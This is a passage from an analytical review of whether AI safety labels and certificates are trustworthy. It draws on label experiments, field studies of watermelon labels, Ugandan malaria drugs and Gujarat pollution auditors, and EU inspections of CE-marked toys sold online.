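Under the same parameters, relying on a system with the badge is worthwhile only if at least 53% of such systems are good. If six in ten systems are bad, this holds until about 58% of the bad ones carry the badge, but if nine in ten are bad, it holds only until about 10% do. The experiment fixed the share of bad systems with the badge at a third. Its predictions assume that buyers know this share, though buyers of real products rarely know how many of the marks they see are false.

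Erlei and colleagues found that, without the badge, doubling the number of bad systems from three to six cost participants 39 coins per ten decisions. Participants who had the badge and faced six bad systems earned 14 coins less than those who had no badge and faced three, so the badge made up for roughly two thirds of the loss. This is a large effect for a badge that a third of bad systems carry, but Erlei and colleagues overstate it when they write that the badge almost entirely offset the doubling.

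The full-disclosure group could identify the one good system with certainty, and almost always chose it when they delegated. But they delegated only 57.7% of decisions, slightly less than the groups that faced three bad systems and had incomplete information. This cost them 147 coins on average, or around 20% of what they would have earned by delegating every decision. The researchers suggest that people may overrate their own judgment, want to stay in control or still distrust AI, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

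This reluctance matters for certification because the theory usually assumes that an honest mark brings in all the sales a seller would make if buyers knew the truth. If many buyers avoid products they know to be good, a careful seller earns less from its certificate and has less reason to pay for one. The full-disclosure group earned about as much as people who had only the badge and faced three bad systems. Keeping bad products off the market may therefore help buyers as much as giving them perfect information about a market full of bad products.

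These findings concern accuracy on short tasks with a clear right answer. Erlei and colleagues note that safety and fairness are harder to measure and communicate, and that users might underestimate safety and fairness risks even with full disclosure.

### Labels and stated trust

The label studies address the simpler question of whether a label makes people more willing to trust and use an AI system. In an early example, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people without expertise in AI and then surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and gender. They used a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and outside auditors check a product against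 them before the foundation awards the label.

Survey participants rated their trust in imaginary AI systems and their willingness to use them from 0 to 100, before and after learning that the systems had received the label. In high-stakes situations such as medical diagnosis or hiring, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness from 53 to 61. In low-stakes situations such as music recommendations, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. Everyone saw the label, so there was no comparison group, and some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

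About 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns. At least a quarter therefore preferred a labelled AI without agreeing that this label addressed their concerns. The interviews suggest why. Interviewees found the label reassuring about data, but it gave them no measure of the AI's accuracy, and some warned that this could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees found that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, meant what they had expected. One interviewee said she could trust a labelled product more because there would perhaps be controls and random checks, though she could not see these herself.

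*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers randomly assigned people to see an AI system with or without a label, which removes the main weakness of the Swiss survey. In the first two studies, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with an AI system called MyJob. Both the system and its "trustworthy AI" label were invented. A simple version of the label gave no details, while a detailed version listed seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group on AI.

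The table shows how much the label raised two ratings on a seven-point scale. "Trust in competence" is the belief that the system is capable and reliable.

| Study | Participants | Label | Trust in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and messages, most of them in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited in the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
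| 2 | As above | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, matched to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The effects were in the same direction across the studies but varied in size. The simple label had twice as large an effect in the second study as in the first, although both used the same scenario and recruitment method. The third study is the best guide because its sample was much larger and more representative. It found the smallest effects, even though it used the detailed label. An increase of 0.64 raised the average intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04, roughly from mild reluctance to indifference.

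The third study also varied the stakes, comparing systems that screen job and university applications with systems that recommend music and television series. De Almeida and colleagues found no sign that the label worked better when more was at stake. Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect for high-stakes systems, but their participants already trusted the low-stakes systems fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

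In the third study, a label on one system also lowered ratings of the other. Each participant rated two systems, and those who saw a label on one rated the other 0.3 points lower for both competence and intention to use than those who saw no label on either. The effect may be weaker in a shop, because participants read explicitly that the unlabelled system had "not received a certification label", which a real seller would be unlikely to advertise. It still resembles the harm that Creane and colleagues predicted for good sellers who remain uncertified.

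### Graded labels and missing labels

A product usually either has a certificate or doesn't, but Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label with three levels. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants from imaginary brands. A green light meant that a product met the Commission's seven criteria to a high degree, yellow to an intermediate degree and red to a low degree. The better the light, the more participants trusted a product, the more willing they were to use it, and the more they said they would pay for it.

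Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light, whereas the buyers in Grossman and Milgrom's argument treat a missing label as a bad sign. If buyers behave like Pfeuffer's participants, a seller whose product would get a red light does better by not applying to a voluntary scheme, because buyers will assume that the product is average. A graded label would then expose bad products only if the law or a large retailer made it compulsory.

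Some products in this experiment also had an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." The slogans did not affect trust, whether or not the product had a label, but the coloured light had a very clear effect. If real buyers respond the same way, an unverified seller has more to gain from a false label than from a better sales pitch.

### When labels do not work

In a preregistered study, whose plan was fixed in advance, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found that trust seals generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification the most, even though they understood seals based on it the least.

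This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, participants who saw the label also read that a specialised foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission group. This description gave them several reasons to trust the issuer. A shopper who sees an unfamiliar seal on a product page usually gets no such explanation, or one that the seller wrote.

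Another possible explanation is a "trust tipping point". *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes this as the idea that a label raises trust in a system people consider untrustworthy but adds nothing once they trust it enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) gives a slightly different version, in which labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at either extreme. Both versions imply that a famous developer gains little from a label. They differ on how much a label helps a seller that buyers strongly distrust, which is the case that matters most for cheap imitations. Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect where initial trust was lower, which fits the first version better, but they did not test sellers with a bad reputation.

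Stated trust may also not predict what people do. The subtitle of *Formal verification for robo-advisors* raises the possibility that proving an automated financial adviser correct doesn't affect how much people say they trust it, but is decisive for how they invest. Conversely, people may say they trust a labelled product and then buy the cheapest one. None of the studies that found a positive effect of labels made participants pay for the product or bear the consequences of its mistakes.

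### False and unfamiliar labels

A label that raises trust helps buyers only if it is true. None of these studies compared a genuine label with a forged one, but in a sense they all tested unearned labels. MyJob was fictional, so no auditor had examined it. The Swiss survey used a real label, the Digital Trust Label, on imaginary systems that had not earned it. Pfeuffer assigned her traffic lights to products at random. The increases in trust came entirely from the label and its explanation, and a forger can copy both.

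In *Beyond Black Boxes*, listing the seven requirements on the label made it more persuasive than the simple version. An honest assessor has to do more testing for each added requirement, while a forger only has to print more words. More detailed labels may therefore help buyers where forgery is rare, but make forgery more profitable where it is common.

Knowing more about AI may not protect buyers from false labels. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people who rated their own understanding of AI more highly responded more strongly to the lights, trusting green products more and red ones less. That is sensible if the label is accurate, but it also means a false green light could mislead confident users more than others.

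People can believe they recognise a mark that does not exist. The British Assessment Bureau's *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem* reports that 31.9% of 1,560 UK adults surveyed said they recognised at least one of three invented trust marks. The Bureau sells certification, so it benefits from concern about false marks. The figure also combines all three marks, so as few as 11% of people may have recognised any one of them. The survey was not about AI specifically, and recognising a mark is not the same as trusting it. Even so, forgers may not need to copy a famous label if they can invent a plausible one.

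An experiment that the company OwnYourAI summarises on its website comes closest to testing a misleading AI certificate. Before using the system, people were slightly less vigilant if it was certified (average score 3.67) than if it was not (3.87). Unreliable systems then fell further short of people's expectations if they were certified. A false certificate can therefore harm a seller in this way, but only if customers notice the faults.

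### What sellers would do

The market of Erlei and colleagues can show why a bad seller would want the badge. In the version with six bad systems, the badge goes to six of the ten systems, four good and two bad. If people who delegate always pick one of these six at random, each gets a sixth of the business, and the four systems without the badge get none. If one of those four forged the badge, its share would rise from nothing to a seventh, and the combined share of the four good sellers would fall from 67% to 57%. If all four forged it, each seller would be back to a tenth, the good ones would have 40% between them, and people would again do better by deciding for themselves.

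No seller in the experiment could do this, because the researchers set the prices, the number of sellers and which systems carried the badge. The experiment therefore could not test whether forgery rises and good sellers leave, as the theory predicts. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out these reactions and that buyers may not be able to trust even a partly informative label once sellers behave strategically. The label studies had no sellers, so evidence on how sellers respond has to come from experiments in real markets, such as the one with watermelon sellers.

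## Field experiments with labels and auditors

A seller who gets a mark can improve its goods to match, put the mark on whatever it already sells, or ignore it. Three field experiments studied sellers and auditors in the markets for watermelons in China, malaria medicine in Uganda and pollution audits in India. None involved AI, but in each market people could not see the quality of the product or report they relied on, and bad products or false reports were already common.

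### What melon sellers know and buyers don't

Fruit sellers in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang used to sell all their watermelons in one pile at one price. *Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2024) measured the sugar in 300 melons, ten from each of 30 sellers. On the Brix scale, 27% scored 10.5 or more, which counts as sweet, and 30% scored 9 or less, which tastes plain. Most of the variation was between melons at the same stall. Households were willing to pay an average of 28% more for better melons, yet 98% said no seller in their local market was consistently better than the others.

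The sellers could have done better. Bai asked each of the 30 to sort ten melons into a better and a worse pile, and asked five local shoppers in each market to do the same. The sellers took about ten seconds per melon, judging by details such as the skin and the sound it made when knocked. About 57% of the melons in their better piles were sweet, roughly twice the share among unsorted melons. The shoppers' better piles were no sweeter than the unsorted melons.

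### A sticker and a laser

In the summer of 2014, Bai recruited 60 watermelon sellers in 60 different markets for an eight-week experiment. All agreed to sell a premium pile and a normal pile for at least the first two weeks. They chose the melons and set the prices themselves. In 40 of the markets, chosen at random, surveyors came every morning to label the premium pile. Some sellers' melons got a sticker that read "premium watermelon", and others had the same words cut into the rind by a laser machine that cost about $8,000. In addition, 675 households kept diaries of the fruit they bought and how much they liked it.

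Neither label was a certificate. Nobody tested a melon before labelling it, so a seller could put either label on an ordinary one. But the laser label cost more to copy than the sticker. Before the experiment, Bai asked 300 other consumers what they would pay for melons with each label. They offered 23% more for the laser label than for an ordinary melon, but only 4.5% more for the sticker, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When asked why they would pay more for the laser label, 78% said that it was expensive and hard for low-quality sellers to forge, which is Spence's condition.

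Half the sellers could also earn a bonus for sweet melons. The table covers the other half, whose only reward for better melons came from their customers. Every row except the first compares labelled sellers with unlabelled ones.

| Result | Sticker | Laser label |
|---|---|---|
| Average sweetness of premium melons (Brix) | 9.7 | about 10.4 |
| Premium melons sold per day | +25 kg | +31 to 35 kg |
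| Normal melons sold per day | −20 to −28 kg | no clear change |
| Sales profit | no clear change | +30% to 40% |

Sellers without a label went back to a single pile as soon as the two weeks ended. Most of the others kept two piles, but only the laser group's premium melons were clearly better than the market average. The two labelled groups differed by more than half a degree, which people can taste. Laser sellers also reported spending longer at the wholesale market looking for good fruit. Some sticker sellers labelled everything except a few visibly bad melons. Their premium melons sold, but mostly in place of their normal ones.

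The profit result is less secure than the sweetness result. It comes from about 30 sellers. In a test suited to small samples, the probability of seeing such a large difference by luck alone was between 6% and 11%. The profit figures also exclude the effort of finding better melons.

### How old forgeries hurt honest sellers

Earlier versions of the paper describe the sticker as widely used and counterfeited. Bai (2017) writes of "negative historical stereotypes" about stickers, and Bai (2021) describes mistrust caused by past bad behaviour. Forgers had long copied the stickers that certify food as "green", "organic" or "pollution-free", and shoppers had come to distrust food stickers in general. This distrust hurt the sellers in the experiment whether or not they had ever forged anything.

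Bai used the diaries to estimate how much buyers trusted each label at first. Buyers who saw a laser label behaved as if there was a 24% chance that the seller could pick out better melons. With a sticker, the chance was 4%. Buyers then learned from the melons they ate. In Bai's model, a melon satisfies the buyer 62.5% of the time if the seller sorts carefully and 30% of the time otherwise, so each satisfying melon roughly doubles the odds that the seller is a good one. One satisfying melon raises the chance from 24% to 40% for a seller who uses laser labels, but leaves it below 10% for a seller who uses stickers.

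By the same arithmetic, a sticker seller must sell a household three satisfying melons in a row to earn the trust a laser seller starts with. Even a careful seller will do this with only about one household in four, because more than a third of its premium melons disappoint. If disappointing melons also reduce trust, reaching that level takes about nine purchases on average. The typical household buys one melon a week, and only 12% of households usually buy from the same seller, so the summer will end before the seller profits from the effort.

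The diaries fit this account. In the laser markets, households that had enjoyed their earlier premium melons were much more likely to buy again than households that had not, while in the sticker markets past enjoyment made little difference. This also counts against the idea that people just liked the look of the laser label, since an attractive label might sell the first melon but would not make the second purchase depend on how the first one tasted.

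Surveyors checked premium melons twice a week without warning and paid a bonus of about a day's profit if both were sweet. Sticker sellers' premium melons became about one degree sweeter, but they seem to have lost two thirds of that gain after Bai stopped the payments. Laser sellers' melons became half a degree sweeter and stayed that way. Without the bonus, customers gave sellers enough reason to maintain the improvement only under the laser label.

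The laser label was both new and harder to copy than the sticker, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its cost from that of its clean history. Bai did not test a cheap new label that nobody had yet forged, as a new AI safety label might be. People in the label studies usually responded well to AI labels, perhaps because they had seen few false ones. If false labels become common, an honest new assessor could start with as little trust as the sticker sellers did.

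### The next season

A year later, Bai's team tracked down 57 of the 60 sellers, and none still sold a premium pile. Surveyors no longer brought the machine round for free, and no seller had bought one.

Bai estimates that a seller would need close to 12 years to pay for the machine, which looks optimistic. At the exchange rate of the time, the machine cost about 50,000 yuan, and the average seller made 4,226 yuan from watermelons over the eight weeks, so paying it off in 12 years would take all the profit from melons. If only the extra 30% to 40% went towards the machine, it would take roughly 30 to 40 years. A larger firm can spread the cost over many more melons, and the company that invented the machine later sold laser-labelled melons in several cities.

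Customers' trust also seems to have disappeared with the label. Bai suggests that they may have taken the label for the brand of a supplier further up the chain, and so learned to trust that brand rather than the stall. Similarly, a small AI developer that builds its sales on a well-known certificate may lose customers when it can no longer pay the fee.

Making the label cheaper would not necessarily help. Buyers trusted the laser label because they thought it was expensive, and they did not know that sellers got it for free. Bai points out that if the machine could be rented cheaply, sellers of plain melons would rent it too, and the label would become worthless. The same could happen if a government subsidised safety certificates for small AI developers. The subsidy would have to lower the fee for good products without making the test easier for bad ones.

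A picture of a seal is easy to copy online, so an entry in a public register or a technical proof would have to replace the laser.

A more basic problem is that people eat melons and find out how sweet they are. The label brought in the first sale, and taste did the rest. In Bai's model, a mark must cost more than an unskilled seller could earn by using it until a customer gets a bad melon and stops paying extra. If h is the chance that a sorted melon is sweet, l the chance for an unsorted one, and d the weight the seller gives to income one period ahead, the mark must cost more than

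(h − l) / (1 − d·l).

With h = 62.5%, l = 30% and d = 95%, the mark has to cost 0.45 times the value of a sweet melon. The cost can be this low because 70% of an unskilled seller's melons disappoint, so buyers soon discover that the seller is unskilled. If buyers noticed only one bad melon in 20, the mark would have to cost about 3.9 times the value of a sweet melon. Buyers of AI products may notice an even smaller share of safety faults, so Bai's result applies better to an assistant's everyday reliability than to its safety in rare cases.

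### A reliable seller in Ugandan villages

Malaria medicine is more like AI safety, because buyers often cannot judge it even after taking it. Many buyers do not have malaria, so a genuine drug may seem useless, and a fake may seem to work because the fever passes on its own. *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) cites research finding that only 38% of adults who sought malaria treatment at a drug shop in Kenya had the disease. Inspecting the medicine also reveals little. When ten surveyors inspected drugs from Ugandan shops, their guesses explained only 3% of the variation in quality.

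The researchers studied how shops in 99 Ugandan villages responded to a reliable competitor. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, the non-profit Living Goods or its partner BRAC recruited a local woman to sell health products door to door. She offered a genuine version of the recommended malaria treatment at 20% to 30% below the local price. The experiment changed the market only by adding this seller, who had no training about fake drugs. The programme did not certify the shops or label what they sold.

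Almost a year later, mystery shoppers visited the shops and asked for malaria medicine for a sick uncle. They bought it from all 93 shops that had it in stock. The researchers tested six pills from each shop with a handheld scanner, which shines a laser on a pill and compares the reflected light with that from a genuine one. In villages without a saleswoman, 37% of these shops sold at least one pill that failed.

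The new competitor reduced the share of shops selling fakes by 15 to 17 percentage points, a drop of more than half. The share is calculated out of all 135 shops from the start of the study, including those that had since closed or run out of the drug. Prices in the shops fell by 16%. Households also became about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest shop sold fakes, so they had noticed at least part of the improvement.

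Some shops may have stopped selling the drug, while others switched to genuine supplies. The number that stopped rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. If it was real and all the additional shops that stopped had been selling fakes, they would account for about half of the improvement, and shops that improved would account for the rest.

Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues attribute the improvement to customers being able to compare the shop with a reliable seller. If a fever that is not malaria spreads through a village, even genuine malaria pills will not work, so customers cannot tell whether the shop cheated them. But if the saleswoman's customers recover and the shop's do not, the shop's drugs are probably to blame. In their model, a second ordinary shop would help less, because both shops could sell fakes without either looking worse than the other. The experiment did not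 test this directly, because no village got an ordinary competitor or a reliable one that charged the full price.

A public body or a trusted developer could try something similar with AI by selling a simple, reliable product at a low price. This would put pressure on unverified sellers without anyone having to certify them. A shopkeeper could send the same emails to a cheap assistant and a reliable one and see which made more mistakes. But parents could not tell from such a comparison which of two toys sent recordings to an insecure server.

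Even in Uganda, the effect seems to have depended on how well buyers could interpret what they saw. In an early account of the trial, the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action reports that drug quality improved less in villages where many people held false beliefs about the causes of malaria. The effect also faded with distance and disappeared beyond five kilometres. Online shoppers don't face such distances, but they may easily miss a reliable toy among 50 similar listings.

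### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

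*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors' reports on plants' pollution were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but when independent engineers measured the same chimneys, only 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention.

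The researchers and the regulator tested a different system by randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to the new rules for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None as a rule | Engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
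| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The engineers usually came about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' were paid the most, and the least accurate quarter were paid the least.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23, or about 80%. The forgery rate, meaning the share of readings over the limit that auditors passed, fell from about 65% to about 14%. Under the usual system, about 56% of readings were truly within the limit and a pass was correct at most 66% of the time, so the regulator learned little from a pass. Under the new system, a pass was correct up to 92% of the time. These figures are approximations from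 the averages that Duflo and colleagues report.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the new rules rather than from hiring more honest firms.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep the higher fee without auditing better. Auditors who faced repeat checks but were not randomly assigned could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. An AI certification scheme that copied only the central pool could not count on the same results.

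About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. The reduction also depends on a few plants with extreme readings, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if those readings are capped.

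The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times over. Accurate reports changed what plants did only where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. A strict AI audit may also change little if developers lose nothing by failing it.

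The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent to reduce pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call these estimates tentative. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if the system ran for more than two years.

### Repeat checks on AI assessors

The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were assigned and paid. It is the closest of the three to AI certification, where the seller usually chooses and pays the assessor. But the Gujarat regulator could require audits and take part in a scheme that assigned the auditors. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes its assigned assessor can go elsewhere, and somebody has to finance the central pool that pays the assessors.

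Repeat checks are also harder for AI. Two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers, so a large difference suggests that one of them is careless or dishonest, but two honest AI assessors can easily disagree. The toy described earlier gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. If two assessors each test it with 10,000 random conversations, each has a 37% chance of finding nothing, so there is about a 47% chance that only one of them finds the fault. A bonus for agreement would then depend largely on chance. To bring disagreement down to 5%, each assessor would need about 37,000 conversations.

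A cheaper check is for the assessor to hand over its questions and the product's answers, so that a second body can rerun a sample of the questions on the same version of the software. The answers might vary a little, but the second body would soon notice if the assessor had invented its results, as many auditors in Gujarat apparently had, though not if the assessor had asked only easy questions.

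Planting faults could help supervisors check whether assessors are accurate. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes what an inspector is supposed to measure and then sees whether the inspector reports the change. This is difficult with a factory chimney but easy with software. A supervisor could pose as an ordinary client and submit a chatbot that gives dangerous answers in long conversations, a fault that PIRG found in real toys. If an assessor certified this chatbot, the supervisor would know the assessor was wrong, even if experts disagreed about how safe the real products were.

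## Inspections of marked goods sold online

In Gujarat, an outside auditor at least had to visit each plant, but most toys sold in the European Union need no such visit. The manufacturer checks the toy, declares that it meets the rules and puts a CE mark on it. Public inspectors later check a tiny sample of what is on the market. Their findings show what can happen to a conformity mark when many unverified sellers use it.

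### How a product gets a CE mark

A manufacturer first works out which EU rules apply. A plush toy with a chatbot and a Wi-Fi connection falls under the rules for toys, radio equipment and hazardous substances in electronics, among others. A single CE mark covers all of them. *CE marking*, a guide on the German government's service portal, warns that the product must meet every relevant requirement before the manufacturer adds the mark. The law also forbids the mark on products that no CE rules cover, such as an ordinary wooden chair.

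The manufacturer then assesses the product's hazards and checks it against the safety requirements. Most manufacturers use harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. For toys, EN 71 covers hazards such as small parts, fire and chemicals, and EN 62115 covers electrical hazards. A manufacturer that follows standards covering every relevant requirement may declare conformity on its own.

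A toy maker must use a notified body, an assessor that an EU state has authorised to check certain products before sale, if no harmonised standard covers a hazard or if it has not followed the standard in full. The notified body examines the design and a sample, and issues a certificate if they meet the requirements. The manufacturer must then make sure that every later toy matches the sample. Some other goods always need a notified body. Shop-counter scales do, for example, because customers pay according to their readings.

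Before the toy goes on sale, the manufacturer puts together a technical file with the design, a list of materials, the hazard assessment, the test reports and any certificate from a notified body. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the mark and keeps the file for ten years. National market surveillance authorities, which check goods already on the market, can demand the file and normally allow 30 days to supply it, but parents have no right to see it.

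In Spence's terms, the file is the expensive part of the mark, because honest manufacturers pay for the tests behind it. A dishonest manufacturer can skip the tests and pay only to print the mark, unless an authority asks to see the file.

### Routes to a false mark

The easiest way to put a safety mark on a product is to print it without assessing the product. Toy Industries of Europe's *The online toy safety gap* (2025), a trade association's report on toys from online marketplaces, suggests that this is common. Parts of one rattle had broken off in the post. According to the association, basic laboratory tests would have revealed all the faults it found, and many toys failed because of their design rather than a defect in one sample.

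A seller can also invent or alter a document. The listing for a toy fish included a declaration of conformity dated 5 November 2020 that cited a 2021 version of a standard. The declaration covered more than 50 item numbers and gave an address without a street. It also left out EN 62115, the electrical standard that the fish failed when the association tested it.

A genuine certificate may belong to a different product. A listing for light-up "trick thumbs" displayed three certificates, two of them identical. The test reports appeared to concern another factory and another toy, which looked very different in the photograph. The reports also covered EN 71, but the thumbs failed a different standard, EN 62115, because a child could easily reach the batteries. The association did not check whether the certificates were authentic, so the seller may have used real certificates for another toy rather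 than forging them.

Finally, the certificate may come from a company with no authority to assess the product. Any consultancy can test a toy and issue an official-looking document, but the law reserves some checks for notified bodies. The European Commission's public NANDO database lists these bodies and the products each may assess, so a professional buyer can check the assessor, though even authorised bodies sometimes pass bad products. The EU has no general public register where a parent could look up a CE-marked toy.

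Another explanation for CE marks on bad goods, and a popular one, is that the letters stand for "China Export". Roithová (2007), a member of the European Parliament, raised this story with the Commission in *China Export (CE) mark*. Martín Frías (2024) raised it again in *The CE marking and China Export marking*, stating that China had created the look-alike logo in 2006. The Commission has said that it is not aware of any such mark, according to *CE marking and the Chinese Export logo* by the CE Marking Association, which advises companies on the mark. The association believes that the supposed Chinese logo is a CE mark with the wrong proportions. Measuring the gap between the letters is not much use to a buyer, because a safe toy can have a badly printed mark and a dangerous toy can have a correct one.

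### What inspectors found

For its 2025 report, Toy Industries of Europe bought toys from the first pages of search results on seven platforms, including Amazon, Temu and AliExpress. All were unbranded or from unknown brands and came from third-party sellers outside the EU. An accredited laboratory tested 70 of them. Only three passed every test, and 60 had serious safety problems, most often small parts that could choke a child.

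The association had picked 13 of the toys because they looked identical to ones already known to be dangerous. Ten matched toys that had failed its tests in 2024, and three were giraffes with suction cups that matched an official safety alert. All 13 failed, but including them made little difference to the result, because 47 of the other 57 toys (82%) also had serious safety problems.

France's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, also made anonymous purchases. In 2025 it checked more than 600 products from seven foreign marketplaces and found that 75% broke EU rules and 46% were also dangerous, as Vimal (2026) reported in *France finds 75% of foreign marketplace products breach EU rules*. Most of the breaches concerned labelling. Electrical appliances did worst, with all of those tested breaking the rules and nearly three quarters found to be dangerous, according to Van Campenhout.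 An official at the authority's briefing called failure rates of this size "part of the business model".

In the largest inspection, customs and market surveillance authorities checked 20,000 toys and small electronic goods at the border, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). More than half did not meet EU standards. Laboratories then tested a selection and found 84% of it dangerous. Ashton's *European product act* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, gives the overall failure rate as 55% and dates the checks to April to June 2025. Among toys checked in Austria, the failure rate was 78%, according to the country's consumer health office, BAVG. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* describes a second phase that covered 11,338 items, including cosmetics and protective equipment.

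| Inspection | Goods checked | Broke EU rules | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy makers' association, 2025 | 70 toys | 96% | 86% |
| French authority, 2025 | More than 600 products | 75% | 46% |
| EU customs, first phase | 20,000 toys and small electronics | 55% | 84% of those sent to a laboratory |
| EU customs, second phase | 11,338 items | 65% of cosmetics, 60% of protective equipment | No overall figure |

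None of these figures is an estimate for all goods sold online, because the inspectors targeted goods they expected to have problems. According to the DGCCRF's *Rapport activite 2025*, the share of dangerous products among its online samples rose from 25% in 2023 to 45% in 2025. The authority attributes the 2025 figure to its focus on sensitive products such as toys, childcare articles and electrical goods, so the rise does not show that online goods became more dangerous. The 84% in the customs action applies only to the items that officials sent to a laboratory, and they may well have sent the most suspicious ones.

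Toy Industries of Europe also has an interest in the outcome, because established toy makers compete with these sellers. Its *New EU Safety Gate report* (2026) blames "rogue traders" for about 97% of official alerts about toys. The association chose only unbranded toys from foreign sellers for its test, which excluded established brands. But an independent laboratory did the testing, and public authorities with no toys to sell also found very high failure rates. The rise from 80% unsafe in 2024 to 86% in 2025 does not establish a trend, because the 2024 test was not limited to sellers outside the EU.

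Counts of official alerts are even harder to interpret. EU states issued 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022. *EU must step up its efforts* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, points out that the increase could mean more dangerous goods, more inspections or better inspections. An alert can also concern ten units or 100,000.

### Whether marked goods were safer

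However accurately inspectors measure the failure rate of marked goods, they can't tell whether the mark is informative without comparing those goods with unmarked ones from the same market. None of these inspections was designed to make that comparison, but the toy test allows a rough one.

According to Toy Industries of Europe's *Data insights* (2025), 44 of the 70 toys (63%) had missing or incorrect markings, such as no CE mark or no address, 74% had incorrect warnings, and 93% had at least one of these faults. The 26 toys without marking faults presumably had a CE mark and the right details. The figures limit how many of these 26 could have been dangerous, but do not give the exact number.

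Ten of the 70 toys had no safety problem. Three of these passed every test, so their markings must have been correct. The other seven broke some rule on markings or warnings. The correctly marked toys have the worst possible safety record if all seven had marking faults (first row below), and the best if the seven had only incorrect warnings (second row).

| Assumption about the seven toys | Dangerous among 26 correctly marked toys | Dangerous among 44 toys with a marking fault |
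|---|---|---|
| All had marking faults | 23 (88%) | 37 (84%) |
| None had marking faults | 16 (62%) | 44 (100%) |

In the first case, correct markings were no sign of safety. In the second, they were a moderately good sign, but most toys with correct markings were still dangerous. Between 27% and 38% of the dangerous toys had correct markings, which corresponds to the forgery rate in the earlier formula. The mark would still be quite useful at that rate if most toys were safe, but only one in seven of these toys was.

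Authorities in seven EU countries bought 14 shop scales online, and the European Commission's *EU tests reveal problems with non-automatic weighing instruments sold online* (2026) reports that 12 passed the checks on markings, warnings and instructions. But only one scale met all the selected requirements, so at least 11 of the 12 correctly marked scales failed something else. The most common fault was sensitivity to electromagnetic fields, which affected 12 scales, and the overall failure rate in the weighing performance tests was 36%. Neither price nor country of manufacture made an apparent difference. A notified body must always assess such scales, but the results do not show whether the bodies missed the faults, the manufacturers changed the design afterwards or the sellers used approvals that belonged to other scales.

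Labeling a product correctly costs less than designing it to be safe. Since most of the French breaches concerned labels, sellers could bring the 75% figure down substantially without making any product safer. Inspectors who checked only markings would then record an improvement.

### Why dangerous goods stay on sale

Goods used to arrive in containers, so one inspection could stop thousands of toys, but many now arrive in individual parcels. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that imports into the EU grew from 1.5 billion items in 2022 to nearly six billion in 2025, mostly because of online shopping. Customs made more checks in 2025 than in 2022, but the rate fell from 203 to 65 per million items.

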